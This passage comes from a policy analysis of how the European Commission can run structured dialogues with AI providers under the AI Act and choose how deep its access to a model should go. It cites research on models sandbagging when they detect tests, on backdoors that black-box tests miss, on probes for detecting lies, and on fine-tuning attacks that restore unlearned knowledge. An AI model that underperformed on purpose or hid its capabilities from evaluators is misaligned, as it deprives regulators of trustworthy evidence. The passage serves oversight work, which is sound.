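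The lack of a public record also makes unequal treatment hard to spot. When the Commission sent its first requests, it skipped some providers because they were already in close dialogue with it. That may have been reasonable, since a formal request adds little when a provider is already supplying the information. But a competitor that did receive a request can't tell whether the others were exempted because they gave good answers or because they had large Brussels offices. EU law requires the Commission to treat comparable cases alike, so it should be able to explain, at least to a court, why it issued an order to one company after giving another three months of talks.

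Finally, answers in a dialogue have less legal weight than they appear to. The Act's fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information apply to answers to formal requests under Article 91, and don't clearly cover a misleading answer in a dialogue. A poor answer in a dialogue also doesn't help to justify a compliance evaluation, and neither do inadequate voluntary documents. The Office should therefore put any important question in a formal request, even if the provider has already answered it informally.

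### The proposal to make dialogue compulsory

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere, wanted the Implementing Regulation to require structured dialogue rather than leave it to the Commission's discretion. On 9 April 2026, while the regulation was still a draft, BSA (2026) proposed that the Commission "shall engage in structured dialogue with the provider" before any decision requesting access, to determine the level of access "necessary and proportionate" for the evaluation.

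BSA complained that the draft left out this step. It reasoned that a dialogue lets the Office find out whether the provider's existing processes and documentation already address its concerns, which could make more intrusive access unnecessary. BSA also objected to the draft's list of what the Commission might demand, which included source code, model weights and the same access as the company's own employees. This helps explain its complaint, since a compulsory dialogue would have given providers a chance to argue against each of these demands before the Commission ordered access.

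The proposal has some merit. A brief exchange would catch an order that misunderstands how a company hosts its model and demands something the company cannot legally give, such as entry to another firm's data centre. But "shall" would have created a new way to contest an order, because a provider could argue in court that the dialogue was too short, covered the wrong subjects or did not address the right level of access. BSA's wording also had no exception for uncooperative companies, so a company could have delayed an order by failing to attend.

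The proposal also faces a legal objection, because an implementing act cannot change the AI Act. Article 92(6) allows the Commission to lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations, and the Commission could perhaps have presented the requirement as one of these, but turning "may" into "shall" looks more like an amendment. A press statement by BSA (2026) on the same day urged the Commission to "remain within the scope agreed by co-legislators", which is hard to reconcile with this proposal.

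The Commission did not adopt a dialogue step before compelled access. Article 2 of the final Implementing Regulation sets out what an access decision must specify and includes no such step. Such dialogue appears only in Article 10(3)(c), which lists an invitation to structured dialogue among the acts that interrupt the limitation period for fines. A provider therefore can't easily use dialogue to run out the time for imposing a fine.

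The Commission seems to have deliberately left out a right for providers to discuss its demands first. It did narrow another clause that BSA had criticised, on switching off the provider's logs, by adding that it may require this only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation. It also wrote that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which partly adopts BSA's test of necessity.

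### Two models from competition policy

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, sets out a more developed form of dialogue. Under Article 8(3), a company the Commission has designated as a gatekeeper can ask the Commission to discuss whether its planned measures would comply with certain duties. The Commission can decline, but its decision must respect equal treatment and proportionality. It can also open proceedings itself to specify what the company must do. The Commission aims to finish those proceedings within six months, must issue preliminary findings within three, and must publish a non-confidential summary so that others can comment.

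The Commission used this procedure to specify how Apple must make its iPhone and iPad operating systems work with other companies' devices. It opened proceedings on 19 September 2024 and adopted detailed decisions on time, on 19 March 2025, after receiving comments from the developers they would affect. Apple then challenged the decisions in court, so the exchange did not produce agreement.

The comparison with the gatekeeper's dialogue is limited. That dialogue is about what counts as compliance, and outsiders such as app developers know a lot about that. A dialogue before access to an AI model is about what the regulator needs to see, which often includes security details that outsiders shouldn't have. But a deadline would be equally useful in both.

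Binding commitments under Article 93(3) of the AI Act most closely resemble those under Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003, which sets out the EU's main competition procedure. Christoph notes the resemblance and warns that if the AI Office's first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that it is reluctant to confront them. Under the competition rules, the Commission must publish the main content of proposed commitments and give others at least a month to comment. Article 93(3) requires neither step.

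Commitments can be slow, although they are often recommended as a quick way to resolve a case. The Commission opened its Apple Pay case on 16 June 2020, over Apple's refusal to let rival payment apps use the iPhone's contactless chip. It set out its objections in May 2022, asked for comments on Apple's offer in January 2024 and made the commitments binding for ten years on 11 July 2024, just over four years after opening the case. In the Google Shopping case, the Commission negotiated over several offers for roughly two years, abandoned the talks, issued formal charges in 2015 and fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017.

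A case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, went much faster. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over a TikTok Lite feature that paid users for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the feature. TikTok's commitment to withdraw it from the EU became binding 105 days later. The remedy was easy to describe and anyone could check it, and the feature was a small part of the business. An AI provider asked to withdraw its main product would fight harder. A fast settlement could probably cover something closer to a possible restriction that Pandit suggested to Soares, which was to cut a model's internet access until the provider has fixed a safety problem.

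Someone also has to check that the company keeps its commitments. In 2009 Microsoft committed to offer Windows users a choice of web browser, but between May 2011 and July 2012 it failed to show the choice screen to about 15 million of them. The Commission fined it €561 million. The failure lasted that long even though every affected user should have seen the screen, so a commitment about an AI company's internal testing, which users cannot see, would need much closer monitoring. The Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks its commitments, if the decision to close rested on misleading information, or if the systemic risks change significantly.

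### How a dialogue could run

Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a chatbot's safeguards stop the underlying model from helping users break into company networks. In reply to a formal request, the provider has reported that the safeguards blocked 995 of 1,000 harmful prompts in its own tests. The Office can't tell from this figure how good the tests were, so it invites the provider to a structured dialogue under Article 92(7).

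The invitation sets an end date 20 working days away. It names the model version and the subjects for discussion, and states that the Office may request access at any point without waiting for the end. The Act prescribes none of this, but a provider that receives it will find it hard to claim later that it misunderstood the exercise. Within a week, the Office asks for:

- the test plan, the instructions to testers and the rules for grading answers
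- full transcripts of the five failures and of a random sample of the successes, drawn by the Office
- a list of differences between the tested version and the one on sale, including filters and settings
- any report by an external evaluator, with a description of the access that evaluator had
- records of how the safeguards have performed since release

The random sample matters because a company's graders can count failures as successes. If the Office reads 50 of the 995 supposed successes and finds no mistakes, it can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 60 of the 995 were failures, which is twelve times the number the company reported. Reading 300 transcripts without finding a mistake would lower that limit to about eight. Even then the Office would have checked only the grading, and correctly graded tests can still be too easy.

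In the second week, the Office and the provider meet to go through the gaps. The people who ran the tests should attend, as well as the lawyers. Within three days, the Office circulates a written record of each question, the answer, the document that supports it and anything the provider has promised to send, with a date. The provider can correct the record, but both versions stay on file. The Office then uses the answers to write its request for access.

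| Question | Answer that narrows the request | Answer that widens it |
|---|---|---|
| Which version did the testers use? | The one on sale, with a matching fingerprint: the Office tests only that version | One with stricter filters: the Office needs both |
| How hard did they try to defeat the safeguards? | Skilled testers spent weeks and kept full transcripts: the Office adds a limited set of new attacks | They used a public list of prompts once: the Office runs a full set of attacks |
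| Does the model behave differently when it detects a test? | The provider measured this and shares the method: the Office repeats the measurement | Nobody checked: the Office may need to see the model's internal signals |
| What happens when a safeguard fails in use? | Records show that staff noticed and responded: the Office leaves monitoring out | There are no records: the Office asks to examine the monitoring system |

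The Office should need stronger grounds to drop a request for access than to narrow it. It could drop the request if a competent external evaluator had already run the Office's planned tests on the right version of the model and was willing to hand over the raw results. It could also do so if the provider withdrew the risky capability and offered to make that binding, in which case the Office would move to a dialogue under Article 93. A promise to do better tests next quarter shouldn't be enough, because the model stays on sale in the meantime.

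### When the provider stalls

A late answer alone is little evidence of bad faith, because an honest provider also needs time to reply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, advises companies to assign internal responsibility for replies to the Office and to set up escalation, legal review and accuracy checks. These steps take days, and a large company may need a week to find out who holds a file.

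The pattern over several deadlines shows more clearly whether a provider is stalling or in real difficulty. A provider in real difficulty usually sends what it has, explains what is missing, and gives a date for the rest and meets it. A provider that is stalling sends presentations instead of the transcripts the Office asked for, or thousands of pages with no index. It reopens questions that the written record shows as settled, asks for a new confidentiality agreement before each document, or brings people to meetings who can't answer questions. It may ask for an extension on the afternoon of the deadline without saying how it would use the extra time, or announce that a new model will soon make the discussion irrelevant.

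Under Article 13 of the Implementing Regulation, a provider that wants to extend a formal time limit must ask before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are sufficiently substantiated and whether the delay could harm the investigation. The Office could sensibly apply the same test in a dialogue and allow one extension.

If the provider misses the new date, the Office should put the unanswered questions in a formal request with a short deadline, so that a misleading reply carries a fine. If the Office already has legal grounds for an evaluation, it can order access at the same time. The Commission can then use the written record to show a court that it tried a less intrusive route and exactly where the provider stopped answering.

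## How deep the access must go

When the Commission orders access to a model, it has to specify what kind it wants, which could range from a customer account to a complete copy of the model. Deeper access lets officials answer more questions, but it also exposes more of the provider's secrets and makes more work for both sides.

### What the Commission may ask for

Article 92(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a model through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2(2) of the Implementing Regulation gives a more specific but open-ended list. Access may include APIs, unspecified "internal access", source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation doesn't define system state, but the term presumably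 covers whatever the system holds in memory during a session, such as hidden instructions and tool settings. The Commission may also request every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

A provider could argue that some of these items go beyond what an implementing act may add. That argument looks weak for weights, because the Act mentions source code as one example of appropriate means, and a law that lets inspectors read the code that trains and runs a model can hardly exclude its weights in principle. The argument looks stronger for infrastructure. BSA pointed out in April that Article 92(3) covers access to the model concerned, and that many providers host their models on other companies' clouds, where they may have no right to grant access. The final text doesn't resolve this, so the Commission would be wise to limit its orders to infrastructure that the provider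 controls.

The final regulation requires that access be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, and Article 2(4) refers to the elements of the model "necessary to achieve the objectives". The provider must also not leave in place constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The regulation therefore sets both an upper and a lower limit on access, and both depend on what each kind of access can show.

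### Asking the model questions

Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, and white-box access covers all internals, including the weights.

These labels are imprecise. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts some kinds of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same term for access to logs, prompts and records of an AI agent's actions, but not to the model's internals. An order for "grey-box access" would invite a dispute over its meaning, so the Commission should list the items it wants.

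The shallowest form of access is the public API, which any customer can buy, so the provider discloses nothing extra. It suits questions about the product as sold, such as whether a chatbot will write malware for a stranger. If the chatbot writes the malware, the tester has an answer, but if it doesn't, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the skill, has learned to refuse, or had its answer blocked by a filter.

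An API with the safeguards off removes most of this ambiguity. The provider supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse, and switches off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block harmful requests or answers. The tester can then measure what the model can do. This access reveals few trade secrets, but a malicious tester could misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of using it to help with a cyberattack.

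Even without safeguards, testers find only what their prompts bring out, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Backdoors are especially hard to find. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model sees a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger has to guess it. *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that black-box tests are unlikely to find even basic backdoors. It adds that white-box tests often can find them, though these tests are expensive on the largest models.

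Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide some or all of this text from customers. Seeing it can help a tester distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is declining to do it, though the text may leave out part of what produced the answer. The text is also commercially valuable because a competitor could train its own model on it.

The nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, which a model may engage in when it detects that it is being tested. METR also said it had only limited access to information it needed to interpret its results.

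Uuk (2026) writes on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, he cites both statements to argue that the Commission needs access to weights and hosting infrastructure. But by his own account, METR needed the model's internal reasoning to detect underperformance. If that means the written reasoning, a provider can show it through an API. The example is good evidence that evaluators need visible reasoning and better documents, but much weaker evidence that they need weights. Charnock and colleagues report that access has improved in more recent evaluations, with some evaluators able to read a model's reasoning. In one case OpenAI also confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

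### Reading the model's internal signals

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities. They help testers detect rare behaviour. If a model starts a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester who can only read its answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. With log-probabilities, the tester can often see the risk in a single attempt, provided that harmful answers start with recognisable words. Log-probabilities are less useful for predicting what an agent will do over hundreds of steps. An expert can also use them to work out details of the model's design, such as the size of its internal layers.

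Activations are the numbers a model computes in each layer while it processes a text. A tester can use them to train a probe, a small program that learns to recognise an internal pattern, such as the one that accompanies a lie. Gradients show how a small change to the activations or the weights would change the output, which lets a tester search for a successful attack instead of guessing. Both activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer the model.

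In November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that how much this access helps depends heavily on the question. They gave simulated auditors different amounts of access, data and computing power and compared the results on three tasks.

The first task used 1,650 small models trained for the study. For each model, the auditor had to estimate the gap between its average predictions for two groups of people. Access to the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries often reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, which the auditor could already see.

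In the second task, the auditor had to catch a developer that sometimes answered a query with the model's answer to a different one. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. When the auditor also saw the raw score behind each prediction and the model's hidden layers, its average detection score rose by about 0.19. The models were tiny, with five inputs each, so the numbers won't carry over to a chatbot. But the Commission faces the same problem, since a provider under investigation has a motive to cheat.

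The third task is the closest to a real evaluation. The auditor had to decide which answers from four open-weight language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, were lies. On average, an auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, which scored 0.90. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A provider could therefore share one layer's activations instead of all of them with little effect on the auditor's score in this test, although scores for one of the four models kept improving with deeper layers.

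The same probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was no better than guessing on two of the models. A regulator could use such a probe to look for kinds of lies it already has examples of, but not to certify that a model doesn't lie.

Other experiments that Goyal and colleagues cite also had mixed results. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data discovered an objective that the organisers had hidden in a model, while a team with only an API did not. But Avi Parrack and colleagues found that lie detectors with access to a model's internals were only slightly better than those without it.

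### Changing the model, and holding its weights

Testers can fine-tune a model to find out whether dangerous knowledge is gone or merely hard to reach, which is difficult to tell from prompting alone. The provider can offer fine-tuning through an API, so the tester does not need to hold the weights. If the results leaked, others could learn from them how to undo the model's safety training.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. To suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone cause harm, they used eight methods of "unlearning", which try to remove a model's knowledge of one subject and leave the rest intact. They had 65 versions of the model, including one that other researchers had published. They then tried to bring the knowledge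 back with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the activations or weights. They measured success with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Version of the model | Score on the biology test |
|---|---|
| Original | 70% |
| After the most successful unlearning method | 26% |
| The same version under the strongest prompt attack | 28% |
| The same version under the strongest tampering attack | 66% |

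A tester who could only write prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues also compared it with secret prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, and it did at least as well on 60 versions. The fine-tuning took no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. Some of the examples were biology papers, but so little training is unlikely to have taught the model the subject from scratch.

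These results show what knowledge the weights contain, which isn't necessarily what a customer can get out of the model. If anyone can download the weights or fine-tune the model, 66 per cent is the realistic figure. For a model sold only through an ordinary API, 28 per cent may be more realistic, at least until somebody steals the weights or finds a better prompt. Che and colleagues argue that tampering also helps to predict which models will be vulnerable to new prompt attacks, but adding tampering results to their predictions only modestly raised the correlation with actual results, from 0.77 to 0.83. They also worked with a single small model, and a frontier model may behave differently.

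An evaluator with a copy of the weights can run every test described so far and invent new ones, all without the provider's help. This access also carries the greatest security risk, because anyone who stole the copy would have the whole model. BSA argues that laws increasingly require developers to guard their weights closely, and that an order to hand them over contradicts that requirement.

Many important tests require reading or changing the model's weights, but very few require the Commission to have its own copy. The provider can run the Commission's fine-tuning jobs, return activations through an API, or let evaluators work on its premises. Charnock and colleagues, who favour deeper access, also say that the weights can stay on the developer's servers.

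There are two exceptions. First, an API supports only the operations built into it, so an expert with a new method may need to work on the weights directly, though that could still happen on the provider's premises. Second, the Commission may need to run the weights on hardware the provider doesn't control if it has good reason to distrust the provider, for instance because the model under test doesn't behave like the one on sale. The Commission can download an open-weight model itself, so it hardly needs the provider to grant access to the weights.

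### Code, data and internal records

BSA wanted the Commission to drop source code from its list, arguing that the measure "does not present added value". Dropping it would have made little legal difference, since the Act itself mentions source code. BSA is largely right about capabilities, because the code that trains a model reveals little about what the model learned. But safeguards are partly ordinary software, and their code can show whether some requests bypass a filter or whether a monitoring system covers every product. It can also reveal engineering methods that competitors would want to copy.

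Information about the model matters as much as access to it. Charnock and colleagues sort this information into four groups (training data, the set-up in which the model runs, internal tests, and safety measures) and describe three levels of disclosure for each. For internal tests, a provider at the lowest level might state only whether its results agree with the evaluator's. At the next level it would describe its methods and sample sizes, and at the highest it would hand over full reports and transcripts.

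The Commission can get much of this through an information request, without ordering access. But a training dataset is usually far too large to send, so the provider would have to let officials search it on its own systems. Records can reveal an unfavourable result that a company left out, but not a problem that its staff never noticed. Charnock and colleagues think that some flaws, including backdoors, would remain very hard to find with black-box access even if the evaluator had the entire training dataset. Disclosure is also risky, because a dataset's composition is a trade secret and test transcripts can contain hazardous details about pathogens.

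### Two scales for grading access

The Code of Practice requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each of these standards:

- **AL1, best practice:** an API to several versions of the model, including one without refusals, with visible reasoning and the option to switch off filters. Evaluators get basic information about the model and at least 20 business days.
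- **AL2, the state of the art:** everything in AL1, plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses, and a detailed description of the provider's own tests.
- **AL3, more innovative:** everything in AL2, plus activations, gradients, the filters themselves, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data, for more than 20 business days.

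Even AL1 gives evaluators much more access than a customer gets, and more than some evaluators have received in practice. For example, external evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2 safely.

The mapping is their own reading of the Code, based on public reports of what companies had done. They expected it to need updating, and it probably already does. In January they knew of no company that had given outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model. By November, OpenAI had agreed to let Goodfire, a company that studies how models work, analyse the internals of its models. If the Code's standards follow what leading companies do, some of AL3 may soon be ordinary good practice.

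In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits by how much the auditor has to trust the company. They estimate the costs "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | API with filters off, reasoning and raw output scores, for weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
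| AAL-2 | Some internals, logs, internal records and staff interviews, for months | Carelessness; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | All internals and continuous monitoring, for years | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

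Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

At AAL-1 the auditor relies largely on what the company tells it, which is awkward for a regulator that suspects a breach. AAL-2 would fit an enforcement case better, although the Commission would have to replace the staff interviews with written questions to the company.

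The research in favour of deep access comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Stephen Casper of MIT co-wrote all three works by Che, Charnock and Brundage and their colleagues, and *Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that evaluate models. The agreement among the three works is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. But Che and colleagues published 64 of their models, so sceptics can check the most important experiment.

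### Whether an API is enough

Industry groups argue that limited access is usually enough. BSA told the Commission that it could fully achieve its objectives through controlled API access with a record of what evaluators do, joint testing protocols, or secure environments in which the developer keeps custody of the model. The Computer & Communications Industry Association agrees that access should be limited. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) says an API should be preferred where documents are insufficient, and that access to a model should be a last resort. It cites Article 78(2) of the Act, which lets authorities request only strictly necessary data.

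Uuk argues the opposite, because API-level tests can't identify some systemic risks and because, in his view, spelling out the Commission's powers in advance makes long legal battles over them less likely. He also asks for an explicit right to test a model both with and without its safeguards.

The two sides are closer than they appear, because a purpose-built API and BSA's secure environments could together allow almost every test that Uuk has in mind. The remaining dispute is mostly about who holds the weights. The industry has the better argument on this point in most cases, because Uuk's evidence shows that evaluators need to see inside a model, but not that they need their own copy. But if "controlled API access" means the API that customers use with an audit trail added, evaluators relying on it would have missed the knowledge that Che and colleagues recovered by fine-tuning.

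BSA's argument from the Code of Practice is less convincing. BSA notes that Measure 3.5 lets signatories offer evaluators an API, testing on the company's premises or secure hardware, and never requires them to provide weights. But the Code describes how providers should meet their duties and doesn't limit the Commission's powers. Charnock and colleagues also read the measure as requiring access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards and to those versions' reasoning, so it hardly supports limiting evaluators to a standard API.

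Article 92(3) lists APIs and other means of access as alternatives and doesn't rank them. If treating deeper access as a "last resort" meant that the Commission had to try an API and fail first, it would waste weeks in cases where API access was clearly not enough. But it seems reasonable to expect the Commission to explain why shallower access would not work.

BSA also worried that a power to "modify" the system state would let officials change a model that customers are using. The Commission kept the word, but an order can specify a separate copy or session so that customers notice no change. Separately, BSA warned that governments with weaker legal protections would copy a European demand for weights. This risk is another reason to prefer tests on the provider's own premises, which would set a safer precedent.

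Uuk asked for model versions with and without safeguards, but the final text does not make this an explicit right. The list in Article 2(2) is broad enough to cover both, especially where employees already use a version without refusals. If no such version exists, a provider may object that it has no duty to build one. The Commission could then ask for fine-tuning access and remove the refusals itself.

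Employee-level access is the broadest item on the list. CCIA Europe called it a dangerous precedent that goes far beyond similar EU rules. Since then, leading companies have begun to offer similar access voluntarily. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, intended to help evaluators understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

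OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access too, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure environment on the company's premises. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), assessors get some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (model versions saved during training). Seven months earlier, BSA, OpenAI's trade association, had dismissed source code access as not worth having.

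These voluntary programmes make it hard to argue that compelled access is unworkable or useless. They don't prove that it would be harmless, because a company that volunteers can choose its evaluators and decide what they see.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the strongest argument for going this far. Apollo, whose business is evaluating models, argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model.

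The Commission can act on only part of this argument. Article 92(3) covers the model under evaluation, so employee-level access should mean the access that employees have to that model and its safeguards, not to everything in the company. The article probably covers earlier checkpoints of a model on the market, since the Commission treats a model's whole lifecycle as one model, but probably not a separate research model that the company never released.

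### The shallowest access that answers the question

These rules and results suggest that the Commission should order the shallowest access that still lets it answer the evaluation's question. This test applies the strict necessity that CCIA Europe invokes and respects the ban on constraints that would impede the evaluation. "Shallowest" should mean the access that exposes the least, because the different kinds of access can't be neatly ranked by depth. For example, a document that lists a filter's weak points could do more harm in the wrong hands than a week of log-probabilities.

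The Commission could apply the test in five steps:

1. Write down the question, the duty it concerns and the version of the model.
2. Decide which results would point to a breach and which would point to compliance.
3. Start with the least revealing access and ask whether it could produce a convincing result of either kind.
4. If it couldn't, name what is missing and add only the access that supplies it.
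5. Before asking for a copy of anything, check whether evaluators could do the same work on the provider's systems.

The third step matters most because failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones. One successful attack through a public API shows that an attack is possible, and deeper access would add little to that finding, but even after a hundred failed attacks, another might succeed. The Commission therefore needs deeper access mainly when it wants to rule something out or when a provider claims to have done so.

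| Question | Access that should usually be enough | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Does the provider have an adequate copyright policy? | The policy and records of how staff apply it | Evidence suggests that the provider ignored opt-outs: add searches of the training data |
| Can the model help someone break into a network? | An API to a version without refusals or filters, with visible reasoning | The provider says it removed the skill: add fine-tuning |
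| Do the safeguards on sale stop a determined user? | The version on sale, with the filters' responses | Some requests seem to bypass the filters: add the filters' code |
| Did the provider report its own tests accurately? | Full transcripts and an API to the version it tested | Repeated tests give different results: add the original logs and settings |
| Does the model have a hidden trigger or objective? | Activations, fine-tuning and training data, on the provider's systems | The provider may be interfering with the tests: run the weights on independent hardware |
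| Does the provider protect the weights against theft? | Security records and an inspection of its infrastructure | Rarely, because the model's answers say little about this |

By the provider's own count, the chatbot's safeguards had blocked 995 of 1,000 harmful prompts. Officials start with the version on sale. If within a day they find a prompt that makes the chatbot write working code for an attack on a company network, they have shown, without access to the model's internals, that the safeguards can fail.

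If the officials find nothing in three weeks, they have learned much less. They can then test the version without safeguards to see how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed. If that version can't write useful attack code either, the strength of the safeguards hardly matters for this risk. If it can, the filters' responses will show how close each failed attempt came to succeeding. If the provider then says that it has trained the skill out of the model on sale, the officials can send a fine-tuning job through the API to see whether the skill comes back. They don't need to hold the weights for any of these tests.

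The test also rules out access that is too shallow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six to spend four months inside OpenAI, under "scoped rules of access", investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Other researchers said the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

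Apollo has the right to explain such limits in public, but it can't order OpenAI to lift them. The Commission could do so if it showed which question the limits had made impossible to answer and which item would make it answerable. If it accepted the narrower access instead, it would have to draw narrower conclusions.

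## Writing the access decision, running the tests and reaching a finding

No access decision is publicly known yet, so the officials drafting the first one will have no precedent to follow. They will need to be precise, because a provider can comply with a vague decision and still leave the testers unable to run their tests.

### What the decision must contain

Under Article 92(4) of the consolidated AI Act, a request for access must include its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, the period for providing access, and the fines for failing to provide it. Article 2(1) of the Implementing Regulation adds the technical means, tools, components and conditions for access. The decision may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how much text it can process in a given time). The European Commission says it requires this detail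 for legal certainty and proportionality.

For the chatbot whose provider reported blocking 995 of 1,000 harmful prompts, a decision might read roughly like this:

| Element | Source | Possible content |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 92(4) | Article 92(1)(a) and (b), and Article 92(3) |
| Purpose | Article 92(4) | To assess whether the provider adequately evaluated and reduced the risk that the model helps users break into company networks |
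| Reasons | Article 92(4) | The provider's formal reply gives a block rate but does not show how hard its testers tried |
| Deadline | Both | Access starts within 10 working days and lasts for 40 |
| Fines | Article 92(4) | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Means and tools | Article 2(1) | An API with visible reasoning and the filters' responses |
| Components | Article 2(1) | The version on sale on a given date, and the same version without refusals or filters |
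| Conditions | Article 2(1) | No change to either version without notice; an engineer on call |
| Technical minimum (optional) | Article 2(1) | 10,000 tokens a second across 200 parallel sessions |

The purpose is probably the hardest part of the decision to draft. The provider will call the order disproportionate if the purpose is too broad, but a purpose that is too narrow may prevent testers checking whether a model helps with cyberattacks from using evidence that it also gives instructions for making a pathogen. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use documents from an inspection for purposes other than those in its decision, but could open a new inquiry into something it had come across by chance. The Court might well apply the same rule to model tests.

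The access decision needs to specify when access must begin and how long it lasts. Under Article 2(4), the provider must give access "without undue delay" as well as within the time limit, so a provider that is ready on day three should not wait until day ten. Both requirements govern when access begins, so a decision that said only "within 10 working days" would leave room for a dispute about when the provider could end access.

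### Constraints that impede the tests

Article 2(2) bans "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Technical constraints could include a low rate limit, missing tools, or a router that sends some requests to a smaller model. "Other" presumably covers contracts and policies. For example, many providers forbid customers to ask for malware and suspend the accounts of those who do, which would end a cybersecurity test soon after it started.

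The word "materially" excludes minor nuisances, but the parties can still dispute what counts as minor. The Commission can avoid most of these disputes by putting numbers in the decision. Suppose the testers have 400 tasks and want 10 attempts at each, and each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, for a total of 2 billion. At 10,000 tokens a second, the run takes about 2.3 days. At 500 tokens a second, it takes about 46 days. Both connections give "access" in the ordinary sense, but with the slower one, a single run could take up all the time available for the evaluation.

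Testers rarely get everything right in one run. If they plan three full runs within ten days, they need 6 billion tokens in 864,000 seconds, or about 7,000 tokens a second. The regulator could include a calculation like this in the decision's reasons to help show that the demand is proportionate.

Testers need fast individual sessions as well as high total throughput. An AI agent works through a task step by step, so extra capacity doesn't speed up a single attempt. If one session produces 50 tokens a second, an attempt takes nearly three hours, and the testers need 200 sessions at once to reach 10,000 tokens a second. Latency adds further delay, and an agent that makes 300 calls to the model and waits 20 seconds for each loses an hour and 40 minutes. If the task has a time limit, the score falls for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

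Safeguards also constrain testing, except when officials are testing the product as sold, so the decision should say whether each test needs the model with or without safeguards. It should also say who pays for the computing, since neither Article 92 nor Article 2 settles this.

### Checking that it is the model on sale

A provider under investigation has a motive to supply a better-behaved model than the one it sells. It could also supply the wrong version by accident, because large companies run many at once.

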